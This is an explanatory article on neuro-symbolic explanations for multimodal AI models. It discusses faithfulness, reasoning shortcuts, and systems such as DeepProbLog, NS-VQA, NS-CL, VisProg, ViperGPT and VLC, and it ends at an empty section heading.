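# Neuro-symbolic explanations for multimodal models

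## What a logical explanation of a multimodal model consists of

Neuro-symbolic artificial intelligence combines neural networks, which learn from examples, with explicit rules or programs, which draw conclusions one step at a time. The network turns an image, a text or a recording into named facts, such as "red light" or "siren", and ordinary software applies the rules to those facts. A person can read the software's steps, so they can also serve as the explanation of the answer. Researchers have applied this idea to multimodal models, which take more than one kind of input, such as images, text and sound. Many multimodal models are a single neural network from end to end. A vision-language model (VLM), for instance, takes images and text and produces text, and nobody can read the reason for its output from the numbers inside it.

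Before deep learning, some programs could give readable reasons for their conclusions. *Symbols and Neurons* (Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, 2026), a review of 273 studies, gives the example of MYCIN, an early medical expert system that could show which rules had led to a diagnosis. But programs of that era coped badly with noisy, complicated settings and could not learn from raw pixels or sound, so people had to supply the symbols. This leaves open the question of what connects a symbol to the thing it names, which researchers call the symbol grounding problem. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1990 paper by Stevan Harnad as the source for this problem.

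One later answer was to let a neural network learn the tie. *DeepProbLog* (2018), by Manhaeve and colleagues, presents a programming language of the same name that combines logical rules with "neural predicates", statements whose truth a network estimates. Its best-known demonstration adds two handwritten digits. A network classifies each image as a number from 0 to 9, and the extended version, *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (2019), writes the addition as one rule: the sum of images X and Y is Z if X shows the digit M, Y shows the digit N, and Z is M + N. The network only has to learn to recognize digits, because the rule supplies the addition.

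Advocates want explanations of multimodal models to have the same structure. Liang, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey and Guide to Multimodal Large Language Models*, describe the goal as explanations that are both data-driven and logically structured. Their example is a scene judged "dangerous" because of smoke, a news text and sirens. The explanation is data-driven because its facts come from the input. The rule gives those facts a logical structure, so a reader can see how smoke and sirens together lead to the verdict and can object to a particular step. Stan and colleagues add that experts can inspect, edit and log such explanations. They also warn that symbolic form alone doesn't make a rule understandable, because that depends on its length, its notation and the names in it.

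### Three ways to explain why a door opened

Suppose an office building has an automatic door with a camera, a microphone and access to the day's delivery notes. A visitor in a courier's uniform gives the name Novak, the door opens, and somebody asks why.

A heat map would explain the decision by colouring the parts of the camera image that counted most, probably the jacket. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, treat such a map as a claim that can be tested by erasing the coloured region, which should change the decision. They also point out that heat maps rely on the assumption that each part of the input contributes independently of the others. This assumption fails for the door, because the uniform has no effect without the name.

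This problem is worse when a model takes several inputs. *Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI* (Agarwal, 2025) describes a diagnostic model that reads a chest X-ray and a clinical note and reports pneumonia. One map highlights the lungs and another highlights words in the note. Both look sensible to a doctor, but the model may not have used the X-ray at all and may have based its diagnosis on a single phrase in the note. The example is a hypothetical one from a position paper, so it does not show how often this happens, but it shows why two separate maps cannot establish whether the model combined its inputs.

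A written rationale is a sentence such as "The visitor wore a uniform and gave a name on today's list." It is easier to read than a map and can mention both inputs. But when developers train a separate text generator on explanations that people wrote, as Jacovi and Goldberg observe, the generator learns to produce convincing text, and nothing ties that text to the decision. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) suggests that training on human feedback may also work against truthful self-explanation in large language models, and that most evaluations check only whether an explanation sounds plausible. The same doubt applies to written chains of thought, in which a model sets out steps before its answer.

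An executed derivation is the list of facts and rule applications that the software went through to reach "open". Stan and colleagues call the usual arrangement a pipeline hybrid. Their toy example is a program that starts a score at 0, adds 2 for fever and 1 for cough, and returns "yes" if the score is at least 2. Anyone can replay the steps and see which line changes the answer when fever is missing.

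### Faithful, correct and persuasive

The rationale may lack faithfulness, which Camburu's *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) defines as the accuracy with which an explanation describes how the model reached its decision. Camburu separates this from giving the right argument for the task. Suppose a single neural network controls the door and has learned that people who arrive at ten in the morning are nearly always couriers. The rationale about the uniform and the name is correct, in that both facts are true and are good grounds for opening the door, but it is unfaithful because the network relied on the arrival time. Conversely, a derivation that starts from a misheard name can be faithful but wrong about the world. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) makes the same point for written explanations in vision-language tasks.

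Persuasiveness is a further property, which *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines as being convincing regardless of whether the model was right or the explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that tests of faithfulness should use neither human ratings of the explanation nor the known right answers. They support this with an invented heat map that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the maps that highlight content words and would use the maps to make better decisions, although no map has anything to do with how the model works.

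Tests that do measure faithfulness interfere with the model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes one from 2018 that scrambles the model's learned weights. If the explanation method still gives the same output, it was not explaining that model. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, where explanation and model give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the steps also match the model's internal mechanism. A rule list fitted to a trained neural network can achieve behavioural faithfulness at best, unless the network happens to work that way internally. An executed derivation has a better claim to explanatory faithfulness, because its steps are the mechanism, at least from the facts onward. Jacovi and Goldberg would still ask for proof, because they hold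 that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs testing like any other. They cite attention weights, which researchers once took for a built-in explanation and later came to doubt. They also think that faithfulness comes in degrees, which suits a system that combines a network with rules.

### From input to answer

Most of the systems in this field share one general form, which Marconato and colleagues set out. An input x goes into a neural network, which reports concepts c. A concept is a named property or object, such as "courier uniform", and its grounding is whatever in the input makes the network report it. An executor, meaning a program, solver or circuit that applies rules exactly, then combines c with a set of rules K and returns an answer y:

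x → (network) → c → (executor with rules K) → y

The rules need only a few logical words. "A and B" is true when both parts are true. "A or B" is true when one part is true or both are. "Not A" is true when A is false. "If A then B" is false only when A is true and B is false. A fuller rule for the door uses all four: if the visitor wears a uniform or shows a company badge, and gives a name on the delivery note, and the order is not cancelled, then the visitor is expected.

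An inference is valid when its starting statements cannot all be true while its conclusion is false. Logicians then say that the starting statements entail the conclusion. An inference can be valid even if its starting statements are false. For example, "all couriers can fly" and "Novak is a courier" entail that Novak can fly. The door's rule does not entail that every expected visitor wears a uniform, because that would swap the rule's "if" and "then" parts.

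Here is the courier's case in full, with the simplest version of the rule. The letter v stands for the visitor at the door.

| Line | Statement | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Uniform(v) | network, from the camera image |
| 2 | Listed(Novak) | network, from the delivery note |
| 3 | Said(v, Novak) | network, from the microphone |
| 4 | For any person p and name n: if Uniform(p) and Listed(n) and Said(p, n), then Expected(p) | rule in K |
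| 5 | If Uniform(v) and Listed(Novak) and Said(v, Novak), then Expected(v) | line 4, with v for p and Novak for n |
| 6 | Expected(v) | lines 1, 2, 3 and 5 |

The rule links text and sound by using the name n twice, once for the note and once for the voice. If the visitor says "Nowak", line 5 no longer applies and the executor cannot reach line 6. The rule itself doesn't specify what to conclude in that case. Many logic programs treat whatever they cannot derive as false, and under that convention the door stays shut.

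Networks usually report probabilities instead of plain facts. Probabilistic systems such as DeepProbLog carry these through the rules, and Marconato and colleagues give the formula:

p(y | x; K) = (1/Z) · Σ over all c of 1[(c, y) ⊨ K] · p(c | x)

The sum runs over every possible combination of concepts. The bracket is 1 if the combination and the answer y satisfy the rules and 0 otherwise, p(c | x) is the network's probability for the combination, and Z rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose the networks give 0.9 for the uniform, 0.95 for the name on the note and 0.8 for the spoken name. If the rules define a visitor as expected exactly when all three facts hold, only one of the eight combinations supports "expected", and its probability is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.684 if we treat the reports as independent. With thirty yes-or-no concepts there are over a billion combinations,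 so DeepProbLog first compiles the rules into a more compact structure.

Some systems of this family use the rules only in training. The Semantic Loss, for example, adds a training penalty for outputs that violate K, but the network produces its answer without K at test time. A derivation printed next to such an answer would be another rationale written after the fact.

*Compose and Fuse* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) tested how well a single network finds the facts and applies the rule in one go, using a setup very close to the courier's case. It placed one fact in a picture, one in synthetic speech and one in text (Erin is friendly, Erin is purple, Erin is red) and supplied a written rule that anyone with all three properties is clean. Four open models with between 5.6 and 8 billion parameters chose among four answers, on 1,000 problems per condition. They averaged 52.0% with the facts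 split this way, compared with 94.6% when all three were in text, 82.4% when all were in speech and 73.2% when all were in pictures. The models therefore did worse with the mixture than with the weakest single input. Blurry pictures cannot be the reason, since the pictures were plain diagrams.

In a related setting, where only one input held the decisive fact, Wang and colleagues asked three of the models to list the facts before reasoning over them. This recovered much of the lost accuracy. The result supports separating recognition from reasoning, as the general form does, though here a language model still did the reasoning instead of an executor. The models are also small and date from 2025, so the figures may not apply to larger or newer ones.

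The study also found that when the three inputs pointed to different answers, one model most often followed the picture, another the sound, and two the text. No user could have known this in advance. The designers of a rule-based system have to write down how it handles such conflicts, so a reader can find the rule and disagree with it.

### Where the chain can break

Recognition is the obvious weak point. The camera network can misclassify a cyclist's yellow jacket as a uniform, or the speech network can transcribe a visitor's "Nowak" as "Novak". Rule-based reasoning about images has always depended on this step. Sarkar, Yu and Idris (2025), in *Reasoning in Computer Vision*, count traceability among the advantages of such reasoning, but note that it needs object attributes and outlines that are often hard to extract from pixels.

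Grounding can fail even when recognition looks flawless. Suppose every courier in the training images carried a parcel. The network may then output "uniform" for any image that contains a parcel, and the door will work for months, until a visitor without a uniform arrives carrying a box. This differs from an occasional misreading because the network's "uniform" concept means "parcel" in every image. A wrong grounding that still yields correct answers under the rules is called a reasoning shortcut.

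Translating into formal language can also introduce errors. The delivery note might read "Novak is ill, Reyes will come instead", and a careless conversion turns it into Listed(Novak). Similarly, a programmer might encode a manager's rule, "only people in uniform may enter", as "if uniform, then may enter", which reverses the condition and admits anyone in uniform.

A rule can be bad even if it is translated perfectly. The rule in line 4 has no date, and the executor always applies it as written, so a visitor who gives a name from last week's note counts as expected if the system still has that note on file.

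A concept missing from the vocabulary is the hardest failure to notice, because it leaves no trace in the derivation. The door's vocabulary has no term for a forged note, or for a visitor who reads the name off a slip of paper in a doubtful voice. A lot of the information in sound is lost this way. Agarwal mentions a sentiment model whose negative output came from a sarcastic tone, although the words were positive. A system that passes on only the transcript drops the sarcasm before any rule applies.

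Exact execution does not guard against any of these five failures, because it guarantees a true conclusion only when the facts are true and the rules are right. If each of the three networks at the door is right nine times in ten, and their errors are independent, all three facts are right about 73% of the time, and executing the rules perfectly does not raise that figure. Marconato and colleagues list interpretability among the benefits of neuro-symbolic systems, but add that it depends on the concepts having the right grounding. A careful evaluation therefore needs to measure both concept accuracy (how often the reported concepts are correct) and task accuracy (how often the final answer is correct), since high task accuracy does not guarantee high concept accuracy.

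## Answering questions about an image by running a program: NS-VQA

*Neural-Symbolic VQA* (Yi, Wu and colleagues, 2018) presented NS-VQA, a working system with the same general form as the imaginary office door example. VQA stands for visual question answering, the task of answering a written question about an image. One neural network turns the image into a table of objects, a second turns the question into a short program, and ordinary Python code runs the program on the table. Later systems adopted this division of labour. NS-VQA's scores are now out of date, since they come from computer-drawn scenes and predate language models writing such programs.

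### The CLEVR test

The scenes come from CLEVR, a collection of 100,000 rendered images and about a million questions that Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues introduced in *CLEVR* (2016). Each image contains three to ten objects, which vary in shape (cube, sphere or cylinder), size (small or large), material (shiny metal or matte rubber) and colour (one of eight). The name alludes to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in the 1900s but was reacting to cues from the people around him. Neural networks could rely on similar cues in earlier collections of questions. For example, a network could answer "What covers the ground?" with "snow" without understanding the picture, because people tend to ask that about snowy pictures. CLEVR's designers balanced the answers within each family of questions so that such guesses would rarely be correct.

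Every CLEVR question also comes with a program. The designers wrote 90 question families, each with one program template and several wordings. Software fills in the template, runs the program on the true list of objects to get the answer, and writes the question in English, so researchers know which steps should lead to each answer. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of multimodal tests, notes that this keeps ambiguity low and allows separate scores for skills such as counting and comparing. In the CLEVR paper, Johnson and colleagues warned that a hand-crafted system with explicit knowledge of the CLEVR world might do well on the test but fail in real settings. NS-VQA is partly such a system, because Yi and colleagues wrote its executor to cover exactly the operations in these questions.

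### From picture to answer in eight steps

NS-VQA's scene parser begins with an object detector called Mask R-CNN, which outlines the objects and labels their shape, size, material and colour. The parser drops any outline with a confidence score below 0.9. A further network looks at each outlined object together with the whole image and estimates where the object stands. For one image in the paper's appendix, the resulting table looks like this (leaving out the coordinates):

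| Object | Size | Shape | Material | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | large | sphere | rubber | grey |
| 2 | small | cube | metal | grey |
| 3 | large | cylinder | rubber | grey |
| 4 | large | sphere | metal | red |
| 5 | small | sphere | metal | red |
| 6 | small | cube | rubber | yellow |

The question asks what the grey ball of the same size as the cylinder is made of. The question parser consists of two recurrent networks, one that reads the question word by word and one that writes the program function by function. Each function name corresponds to a short piece of Python code, and the executor passes the output of one piece to the next:

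| Step | Function | Effect | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | scene | list all objects | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| 2 | filter_shape[cylinder] | keep the cylinders | 3 |
| 3 | unique | take the only object in the list | object 3 |
| 4 | same_size | find the other objects of that size | 1, 4 |
| 5 | filter_color[gray] | keep the grey ones | 1 |
| 6 | filter_shape[sphere] | keep the spheres | 1 |
| 7 | unique | take the only object in the list | object 1 |
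| 8 | query_material | look up its material | rubber |

In the notation of the general form, the object table is c and the program takes the place of the rules K. Unlike the rule for the door, the program comes from a neural network, which writes a new one for each question. A reader therefore has to check the table against the picture and the program against the question. If the scene parser had labelled object 1 as metal, the answer would have been "metal", and the mistake would be visible in the first row of the table.

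A right answer does not confirm every step of this trace. Object 1 is the only grey ball in the picture, so a program that ignored the cylinder would also return "rubber". The CLEVR paper uses the term "effective question" for the shortest program that still gives the same answer. For many CLEVR questions, it is shorter than the full question. On questions about an object's attributes, the neural networks that Johnson and colleagues tested made more errors as the effective question got longer, but the length of the full question made no clear difference.

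### Training on 270 programs

Yi and colleagues trained the scene parser on 4,000 images, which they generated with CLEVR's software because the original images lack outlines of the objects. They first trained the question parser on 270 questions with their correct programs, three from each question family. They then trained it on questions paired only with answers, using REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning method. The parser generated a program, the executor ran it, and a correct answer earned a reward that made similar programs more likely.

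NS-VQA answered 99.8% of CLEVR's validation questions correctly. People had scored 92.6% on a sample of CLEVR questions, and the strongest competitor, which learned from all 700,000 training programs, scored 99.1%. NS-VQA's accuracy depended heavily on how many programs it started with. It was 89.5% with 180 programs and 74.4% with 90. NS-VQA needs so little data largely because its executor doesn't have to learn to count or compare.

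The reward in the second phase depends only on the answer, so a wrong program can be rewarded if it produces the right answer. Mao, Gan and colleagues (2019) call such programs spurious in *The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner*. In their example, a red object is to the left of both a sphere and a cube. If the question is about the red object left of the sphere, a program that selects the red object left of the cube gets the same reward.

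### Checking the program as well as the answer

CLEVR supplies the correct program for every question, so researchers can measure how often a system writes that program, a test known as program recovery. Yi and colleagues argue that an interpretable model should pass this test as well as give the right answer. They compared NS-VQA with IEP, which Johnson, Hariharan and colleagues presented in *Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning* (2017).

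IEP also writes a program, but each function in it is a small neural network, called a module. IEP connects the modules in the order that the program gives. The modules pass each other grids of numbers instead of lists of objects, and a classifier turns the last grid into an answer. Modules with the same number of inputs share the same generic design, so only training determines what a step named filter_color[red] does. In the IEP paper, Johnson and colleagues offer some evidence that the modules do what their names suggest. For instance, swapping "left" for "right" in a program drastically changed both the answer and the objects that influenced it. Mao and colleagues later tested IEP with simple questions, such as how many red objects there are. It got 90.6% of them right, while their own system got 98.7%.

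With 500 annotated programs, NS-VQA recovered 88% of the correct programs, and with 9,000 it recovered nearly all. With 9,000, IEP recovered only about half, although Johnson and colleagues report that it answered 88.6% of questions correctly. According to Yi and colleagues, IEP tended to "fake a long wrong program that leads to the correct answer". This seems to result from scarce annotations, because the IEP paper reports near-perfect programs when the generator is trained on about 20,000 of them.

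Vedantam, Desai and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilistic Neural-symbolic Models for Interpretable Visual Question Answering*, reduced the number of annotated programs needed. They treat the program as an unknown to be inferred, and they train another network to reconstruct the question from it. A program that leaves out half of the question therefore scores badly even if its answer is right. With 1,000 annotated programs, their model wrote the correct program 93.9% of the time, compared with 63.1% for a baseline adapted from IEP. That baseline did better with 1,000 annotations than IEP did with 9,000 in Yi and colleagues' test, so these figures depend on the set-up. Vedantam and colleagues left out very long questions when choosing the annotated examples and reported the best 15 of 20 runs. Given an image and the answer "yes", their model can also propose programs that would lead to that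 answer, and a reader can check whether the programs are consistent with one another.

They also describe an extreme case of right answers with useless programs. An earlier system called N2NMN, trained without any annotated programs, scored 96.2% on SHAPES, a smaller test with yes-or-no questions. Its modules could use the words of the question directly. Vedantam and colleagues explain that this let information bypass the program, so the program no longer had to account for the answer.

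Program recovery measures whether the steps are correct for the question, but not whether they are faithful to how the model reached its answer. NS-VQA executes its programs exactly, so even a spurious program is a faithful record of how it reached the answer. With IEP, a correct program can still be unfaithful if the modules don't do what they are named for.

Another weakness of the test is that two different programs can mean the same thing. Yi and colleagues show an NS-VQA program that finds the thing in front of the brown thing, intersects the result with the list of all objects, and reports the colour. They present it as a failure, but intersecting with all objects changes nothing, so the program is equivalent to the correct one. Mao and colleagues run each program on the true object table and check the answer. This accepts programs with harmless extra steps, but it also accepts a spurious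 program that happens to give the right answer in that scene. Running each program on many scenes would identify the spurious ones, since a spurious program gives a wrong answer in at least one of them.

### Shape learned from colour

NS-VQA's worst result came on CLEVR-CoGenT, a variant of the CLEVR test. In its split A, every cube is grey, blue, brown or yellow and every cylinder is red, green, purple or cyan. Split B swaps the two palettes, and spheres can have any colour in both. After Yi and colleagues trained it on split A, NS-VQA correctly answered 99.8% of the questions about split A and 63.9% of those about split B. The split B score was the lowest in their comparison, in which IEP scored 73.7%.

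They traced this to the scene parser, which had learned to tell shapes by colour. A red cube in split B could thus be recorded in the table as a cylinder, and the executor would count it among the cylinders without any error. The trace would still be valid and faithful. Colour served as a reasoning shortcut on split A, as the parcel did in the courier example. The correct shape labels used in training could not prevent this, and checking concept accuracy on more images from split A would not have revealed it.

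Yi and colleagues tried several repairs, all of them to the scene parser alone:

| Scene parser | Accuracy on A | Accuracy on B |
|---|---|---|
| trained on A | 99.8% | 63.9% |
| the same, then tuned on 1,000 images from B | 64.9% | 98.9% |
| the same, then tuned on 4,000 images from A and 1,000 from B | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| trained on A, with a shape network that sees only greyscale | 99.6% | 98.4% |
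| trained on ordinary CLEVR images | 99.8% | 99.7% |

Tuning on split B alone seems to have replaced one set of colour associations with the opposite one. The greyscale network solved the problem without any images from split B, but someone first had to realize that colour was the cause. The last row shows that the question parser and the executor were never at fault, even though the parser had been trained only on split A. Separating the parts let the researchers find the faulty one and replace it.

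### Questions that people wrote

For another variant, CLEVR-Humans, the IEP researchers asked crowd workers to write questions about CLEVR images that a smart robot would struggle to answer. NS-VQA got 67.8% of these right when it started from 500 or 1,000 annotated CLEVR programs. Starting from 18,000, NS-VQA got 67.0% and IEP got 66.6%. NS-VQA's advantage was large only when programs were scarce. With 100 programs, it got 60.2% and IEP got 38.7%.

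The extra programs didn't help, which suggests that the limit is something else, probably the set of functions. In the IEP paper, Johnson and colleagues mention a question about the colour of the object with a unique shape, which CLEVR has no function to find. They also note that people use "left" and "right" differently from CLEVR, which defines them by the direction of the camera. NS-VQA has the same functions as IEP. When a question doesn't fit them, its parser can only write some other program that might earn the reward, and the trace doesn't show that the question meant something else. Nobody has written correct programs for these questions, so program recovery can't reveal the substitution.

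### When the program fails to run

Sometimes a function in a program receives the wrong type of input. If the question parser had left out step 3 in the example above, same_size would receive a list instead of the single object it needs. NS-VQA then raises an error flag and picks an answer at random from those the last function could give. For query_material these are "rubber" and "metal", so the guess is right half the time, and a correct guess counts towards accuracy like any other right answer.

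The trace then explains why the program failed, but not why the system gave that answer. An accurate explanation would be "step 4 received the wrong type of input, and the system picked 'rubber' by chance". If a user interface showed the program and the answer without the error flag, it would present a random guess as the result of reasoning. Such guesses can't have been common on CLEVR, where overall accuracy was 99.8%. They may be more common with questions that people write, but Yi and colleagues give no figures.

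Mao and colleagues' Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner (NS-CL) handles this better by stopping and reporting that no such object exists or that the description fits several objects. In one of their examples, a question mentioned a blue metal cylinder, and the program stopped at the first step. The readout listed the cylinder's material as rubber, so the trace led directly to the recognition error.

### Probabilities instead of labels

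NS-VQA's table contains hard symbols, which means that an object either is a cube or isn't. NS-CL works with degrees. A network turns each object i into a list of numbers, o_i. For each attribute, such as shape, a further network converts this list into a vector, and each concept, such as "cube", has a learned vector v of its own. The closer the two vectors are, the more probable the concept:

Pr[object i is a cube] = σ((⟨ShapeOf(o_i), v_cube⟩ − γ) / τ)

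The angle brackets stand for the cosine similarity of the two vectors, γ and τ are constants that shift and scale it, and σ maps the result to the range from 0 to 1. The executor represents a set of objects as a list with one such number per object. To filter by a concept, it keeps the smaller of each object's current number and its score for the concept. To check whether the set contains anything, it takes the largest number, and to count the objects, it adds the numbers.

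Suppose three objects score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 for "red" and 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9 for "cube". Filtering by both concepts leaves 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2. NS-CL would give 0.8 for the existence of a red cube and count 1.6 red cubes. A system with hard symbols and a cut-off at 0.5 would count two red cubes, the first and second objects.

This helps with training. With hard labels, a small adjustment to the network that raises the second object's score for "red" from 0.6 to 0.61 doesn't change the answer, so the network can't learn whether the adjustment helped. In NS-CL, the same adjustment raises the count slightly, so an error in the answer can pass back through the executor and correct the concept vectors. NS-CL can therefore learn what "red" looks like from questions and answers alone, whereas NS-VQA needed labelled attributes and annotated programs. NS-CL scored 98.9% on CLEVR after training on 5,000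 images, and it classified the objects' attributes with about 99% accuracy. MAC and TbD, two strong neural systems of the time, fell to 67.3% and 54.2% with a tenth of the images.

NS-CL still depends on a lot of human help. Mao and colleagues gave it an object detector trained on 4,000 images with bounding boxes, a list of the words that name concepts, the set of functions, and a curriculum that begins with easy questions about small scenes. Without the small scenes at the start, recognition stayed at the level of random guessing. Despite using probabilities, NS-CL too relied on colour to identify shape when it learned its concepts directly from split A of CLEVR-CoGenT. It reached 98.9% on split B only after the researchers pretrained and froze the attribute networks.

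NS-CL's soft values make the trace harder to read, since nobody can point to 1.6 red cubes in a picture. The numbers are also not quite probabilities once the executor has combined them. For the first object, a system like DeepProbLog would multiply 0.9 by 0.8 and get 0.72 if the two are independent, whereas NS-CL's rule gives 0.8. Mao and colleagues note that the system can switch to hard symbols after training. The trace is then as readable as NS-VQA's, but the reader can no longer tell whether "red" stood for 0.51 or 0.99.

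### From drawn scenes to photographs

Mao and colleagues also tested NS-CL on VQS, a set of questions about real photographs, where its accuracy was comparable to that of two neural baselines. In one trace they print, the system reaches the right answer even though it picked out a dish instead of the cake the question was about.

Tang and Ma (2020), in *Interpretable Neural Computation for Real-World Compositional Visual Question Answering*, applied the design of NS-VQA to GQA, a collection of about a million questions on photographs. Photographs contain many more kinds of objects than scenes of cubes and cylinders. GQA has 1,702 classes of objects and 310 kinds of relations, of which Tang and Ma kept the most frequent 500 and 50. The best scene parsers of the time found only about 25% of the relations in a photograph, and Tang and Ma estimated that purely symbolic execution needs around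 90%.

They therefore used a neural network to produce the answer. Their executor still runs the steps that select objects, for example the piece of furniture to the right of a bird. It skips the steps that would return "yes", "no" or a word, and passes the selected image regions to LXMERT, a network pretrained on images and text. The accuracy was competitive with other systems in 2020. But the program only shows which regions the network received, and the step from those regions to the answer is again hidden inside a neural network.

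## Generated code, a language model or a compiled circuit as the reasoner

NS-VQA's networks could recognize only cubes, spheres and cylinders, and its programs could use only the functions that CLEVR's questions need. Since 2022, several research groups have replaced these specially trained parts with large general models, which recognize far more and can work without training for the task. These groups still separate perception from reasoning, but they differ on what should do the reasoning: a program written by a language model, a language model given a description of the image, or a fixed logical circuit. *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?* (Chen, Vergari and Zhao, 2026) compares these designs on the same images and rules.

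### A language model that writes the program

*Visual Programming* (Gupta and Kembhavi, 2022) presented VisProg, in which the language model GPT-3 writes the program. The prompt contains about twenty questions with hand-written programs, followed by the new question, and GPT-3 writes the matching program without receiving the image. Each line of the program calls one of 20 modules. For "Is the vehicle in the top of the image?", the program locates the top of the image, crops it, searches the crop for vehicles, counts them, and returns "yes" if the count is above zero. VisProg also saves the inputs and outputs of each step as a strip of pictures, which Gupta and Kembhavi call a visual rationale.

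On a sample of the GQA questions about photographs, VisProg answered 50.0% correctly. ViLT, the question-answering network that VisProg calls for simple steps, got 47.8% when given the whole question. Gupta and Kembhavi then read about 100 rationales per task to find the causes of errors. On GQA, the most common cause was a wrong program, which affected 16% of the samples. The rationales also helped in rewording instructions. In a task that involved naming people and objects in photographs, changing "CEO of IBM" to "most recent CEO of IBM" gave a better list of names. Such changes raised the naming score from 63.7 to 75.7 out of 100.

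*ViperGPT* (Surís, Menon and Vondrick, 2023), introduced a few months later, uses ordinary Python. The language model Codex receives a description of the available functions, such as one that finds objects and one that estimates depth, and writes a program that calls them. In one example, the question is how many muffins each child can have for it to be fair. The program finds 8 muffins and 2 children in the photograph, divides, and returns 4. A reader can check both counts against the photograph and decide whether "fair" means an equal split.

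Surís and colleagues write that their approach "guarantees faithfulness by construction", since the answer comes directly from the values in the trace. This is convincing for the muffins. In another of their examples, the user asks for a drink with zero alcohol. The program finds the drinks, uses a vision-language model to identify each one, and queries GPT-3 about whether a drink of that name contains alcohol. The trace records GPT-3's output, "no", but the reason for it is as hidden as in any other neural network. The guarantee therefore covers only the order of the calls and what they returned. A one-line program that passed the whole question to a vision-language model would also satisfy it, even though the trace wouldn't show how the model reached its answer.

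ViperGPT's programs can also contain silent defaults, much like NS-VQA's random guesses. In two programs for questions about videos, if the search for a boy or a dog finds nothing, the next step uses the whole frame, so a variable called "boy" may hold an image with no boy in it.

To measure each module's importance, Surís and colleagues replaced one module at a time with a version that provides no information. For example, the search function could always return the full image. If accuracy hardly drops, the module contributed little, even if its name suggests otherwise. On the task of finding the object a phrase describes, the vision modules and the Python operations were about equally important.

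### A language model that reads a description

Qiao, Duan and colleagues (2024) proposed a simpler division in *Prism*, where a VLM describes the image in words and a language model answers the question from that description. They built Prism mainly to measure VLMs' perception separately from their reasoning.

The instruction to the VLM can be a general request to describe the scene, or the language model can read the question first and add what to look for. For a question about the value of the smallest bar in a chart, it would add "the heights of all bars and their values". With GPT-4o as the describer and GPT-3.5 as the reasoner, this addition raised accuracy on the MMStar test from 48.4% to 54.5%. With GPT-4o in both roles, Prism reached 61%, compared with 61.6% for GPT-4o answering directly, so a strong model can put nearly everything it needs for these questions into words.

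The description is an explanation that readers can easily check against the picture, but no derivation leads from it to the answer. The language model also doesn't receive any facts that the describer leaves out. In one example, a small VLM was told to pay attention to a man's hair and described his shirt and trousers instead. Qiao and colleagues report that the language model often declined to answer because the description lacked the necessary clues. When they compared Prism with other systems, they replaced these missing answers with random choices.

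### From two handwritten numbers to their sum

Chen and colleagues' own system, VLC, uses a VLM only to name concepts and leaves the rest to a circuit. One of its tasks is adding two handwritten numbers. The VLM receives the image, five worked examples and a request to name the two numbers, and it replies "640, 280". Ordinary software converts the numbers to binary, where each column is worth twice as much as the one to its right, and passes the digits to the circuit:

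| Column value | 512 | 256 | 128 | 64 | 32 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 640 (a) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 280 (b) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum (s) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The bottom row is 512 + 256 + 128 + 16 + 8 = 920. The circuit works from right to left and applies three formulas in each column i, where c is the carry from the column before:

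x_i = (a_i and not b_i) or (not a_i and b_i)

s_i = (x_i and not c_i) or (not x_i and c_i)

c_(i+1) = (a_i and b_i) or (x_i and c_i)

The first formula is true when exactly one of the two digits is 1. The second adds the carry, and the third gives the carry for the next column. In the example above, no column has a 1 in both numbers, so every carry is 0. For 3 + 1, or 11 + 01 in binary, the right-hand column has two 1s, so its sum digit is 0 and it carries 1. The next column has a single 1 plus the carry, so it also gives 0 and carries 1. The result is 100, which is 4.

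### How an XOR rule becomes a circuit

The first addition formula is an "exclusive or", or XOR. For a longer row of 0s and 1s, XOR is true when the number of 1s is odd. Another of Chen and colleagues' tasks is to compute it for a row of handwritten digits. With three digits n1, n2 and n3, the rule has two steps:

z = (n1 and not n2) or (not n1 and n2)

y = (z and not n3) or (not z and n3)

A Boolean circuit represents such formulas as a network of gates. Each gate computes one "and", "or" or "not", and wires carry its output to the next gate. VLC's compiler, pySDD, builds a type of circuit that allows "not" only directly on the inputs. The expression "not z" therefore has to go. It means that n1 and n2 are equal, so the compiler can replace it with (n1 and n2) or (not n1 and not n2). One circuit that meets the requirement is:

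y = [((n1 and not n2) or (not n1 and n2)) and not n3] or [((n1 and n2) or (not n1 and not n2)) and n3]

For the digits 1, 0, 0, "n1 and not n2" and "not n3" are both true, so the first square bracket is true and the answer is 1. For 1, 1, 1, the second square bracket is true instead. Seven digits need six XOR steps instead of two, and the compiler does this work once, before the system receives any images.

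The compiled circuit always gives the same answer as the original rule, but its gates need not follow the rule's steps. In VLC, the compiler arranges the gates along a randomly chosen tree. A person would probably find the two-step rule easier to follow, and a user interface could show it with the recognized digits filled in. In the terms of the first section, this display would be behaviourally faithful to the circuit without reproducing its internal steps.

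Compiled circuits are most useful when a system has to add up the probabilities of many combinations, as DeepProbLog does. VLC passes on plain 0s and 1s, so it doesn't need to do this. When Chen and colleagues replaced the XOR circuit with a short Python program, accuracy barely changed. VLC's advantage comes from applying the given rule exactly, and a program can do that as well as a circuit.

### Training on three objects, testing on seven

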